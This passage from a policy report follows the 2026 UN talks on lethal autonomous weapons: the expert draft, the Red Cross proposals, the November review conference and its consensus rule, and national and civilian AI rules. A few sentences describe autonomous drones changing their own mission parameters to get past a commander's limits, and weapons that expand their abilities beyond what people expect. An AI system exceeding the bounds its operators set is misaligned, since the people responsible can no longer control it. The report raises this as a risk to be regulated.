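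In other respects the definition is broad. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that it depends on what a system can do. On that reading, the South Korean sentry gun would count even if soldiers authorised every shot. Sari also notes that the final text dropped a requirement in earlier drafts that the components be "functionally integrated". In a network where any of several sensors may supply the target, a radar or a data-processing centre could become part of an autonomous weapon just because it might contribute to an attack. States might have to review it under Article 36, though Sari doubts that the negotiators intended this.

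The rest of the text affirms that the laws of war apply, lists prohibitions, and requires human judgement and control. It also includes measures to reduce risk from design to use and to keep people accountable. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets an area and a time limit and then lets the drone choose targets could claim to have exercised control.

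The text lost substantial content in its last week, including a paragraph dealing partly with manufacturing, which In den Bosch removed. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice.

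France listed other gaps, including missing limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters. A drone allowed to widen its search area or extend its deadline can undo its commander's limits, and more capable AI would have more ways to do so. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the text sufficient to begin negotiations.

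### What the Red Cross would add

According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and those that target people. The experts' July draft already prohibited use where the effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore concentrated on what the draft lacked.

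The Red Cross proposed a ban on developing or using weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk illegal killing, since a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The 1997 mine treaty already bans the simplest such weapon, the anti-personnel mine, for its members.

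The other proposal would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target only while it carries them, and it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a drone reaches it. Under this rule, a drone could choose to attack an army lorry by itself, but a person would have to make the decision to attack a baker's van loaded with shells. The restriction would make mistakes less likely, but it would also give armies a reason to move more ammunition in civilian vans, which would endanger other civilian vans.

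Neither proposal is in the September text. The Red Cross had asked states to restore the restriction on targets, which earlier drafts contained.

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with 128 member states. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. Stanciuc (2026), relaying reports by Politico and NPR in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so members continued the talks informally.

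A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed what happened to the wording:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
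| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Negotiators announced the deal on Saturday. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide whether it should be legally binding only after it is drafted.

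Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States, which preferred voluntary norms, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In September it had asked for several years of work, more sessions, and subgroups of legal and technical experts. Granting those requests could help a serious negotiation, but it could also prolong one that achieves nothing.

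European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to a seven-state group that led the push for a treaty, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. They did not list China, whose delegate had asked in September only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

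*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, claims more support in its headline than Jurist reports. According to Jurist, the 98 either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and a state that is open to talks may still reject the result.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Løvold saw a victory for Russia and the United States. The decision goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now draft an instrument and not just elements of one. But the decision does not guarantee that the instrument will contain a ban or have legal force, so Løvold's assessment is more accurate.

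Even if negotiations succeeded, a protocol would take effect late. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force 33 months after states adopted it. If members adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and it took equally long, it would apply from about August 2031, only four months before the five-year test proposed earlier ends. It would bind only the states that had joined, and the United States might take years to join, as it did with the laser protocol.

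### How one state can stop 128

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a decision passes without a vote if no member objects, so any member can block it. This makes agreement difficult even when members are very willing. If each of 128 states independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28 percent of the time. Real governments influence one another, but a single determined opponent can still block a text.

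The rule also affects a text before anyone objects to it. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia had less to fear from failure because it was content with the existing law.

Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, as Panama noted in September. The states at that conference would still have to agree on the text. Supporters could also write a separate treaty outside the convention, as states did for cluster munitions, or use the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

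Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* reports that 164 states supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, when the CCW had only 126 members. Two years later, 156 states voted in favour in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The United States voted for the first resolution but joined Russia in opposing the 2025 one. The resolutions are not binding. The 2025 text asked the CCW's members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation" but did not start negotiations in the Assembly.

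The Arms Trade Treaty shows what that route can achieve. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus, and within a week the General Assembly adopted it by a large majority. China abstained but joined in 2020. In 2017, 122 states at a conference set up by the Assembly voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

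A separate autonomous weapons treaty could include the Red Cross's ban on targeting people and could be ready sooner, but it would probably lack the United States and Russia, whose armies are the main subject of the forecast. India, South Korea and South Africa all warned in September against splitting the work between forums. The treaty might still affect non-members if its members stopped their companies from supplying parts for banned weapons, although many of those parts are ordinary cameras and chips. Supporters have a small chance of getting a CCW rule that binds the main powers, and a better chance of getting a stronger rule outside the CCW that doesn't bind them.

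### National rules and political promises

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It contains the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" mentioned earlier. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They need not approve supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

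The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it isn't a legal limit because the Pentagon can rewrite it. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements would reveal growth in autonomy but not stop it. The 2025 act also states a policy that AI should not undermine the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Stanciuc.

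The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise legal reviews, testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. Its first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

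China has sounded more favourable to a ban. In 2018 it called for a treaty against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not against developing them. It described these weapons by five features: they are lethal, no person intervenes at any point in the mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, a drone with a working off switch would not be banned. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so China would give up very little.

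The fifth feature is the closest any of the three leading military powers has come in these talks to naming the danger of self-improving weapons. But China applied it only to weapons that are also impossible to stop, so it would not prevent an army from deploying a self-improving drone that its operators could still recall.

### Civilian AI laws leave armies out

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must follow the act for the civilian version. The act also applies when a police force takes over a military system. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence.

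California's law on advanced AI, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer therefore has to plan for a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon, but not for harm from the Pentagon's lawful use of the same model.

Civilian laws can still affect armies indirectly, through the commercial models that armies buy. A law that delayed a new model would delay it for military customers too, and one that required more safety testing would give them a safer product. But a government could avoid the European rules by moving its most advanced AI work into a laboratory that serves only the armed forces.
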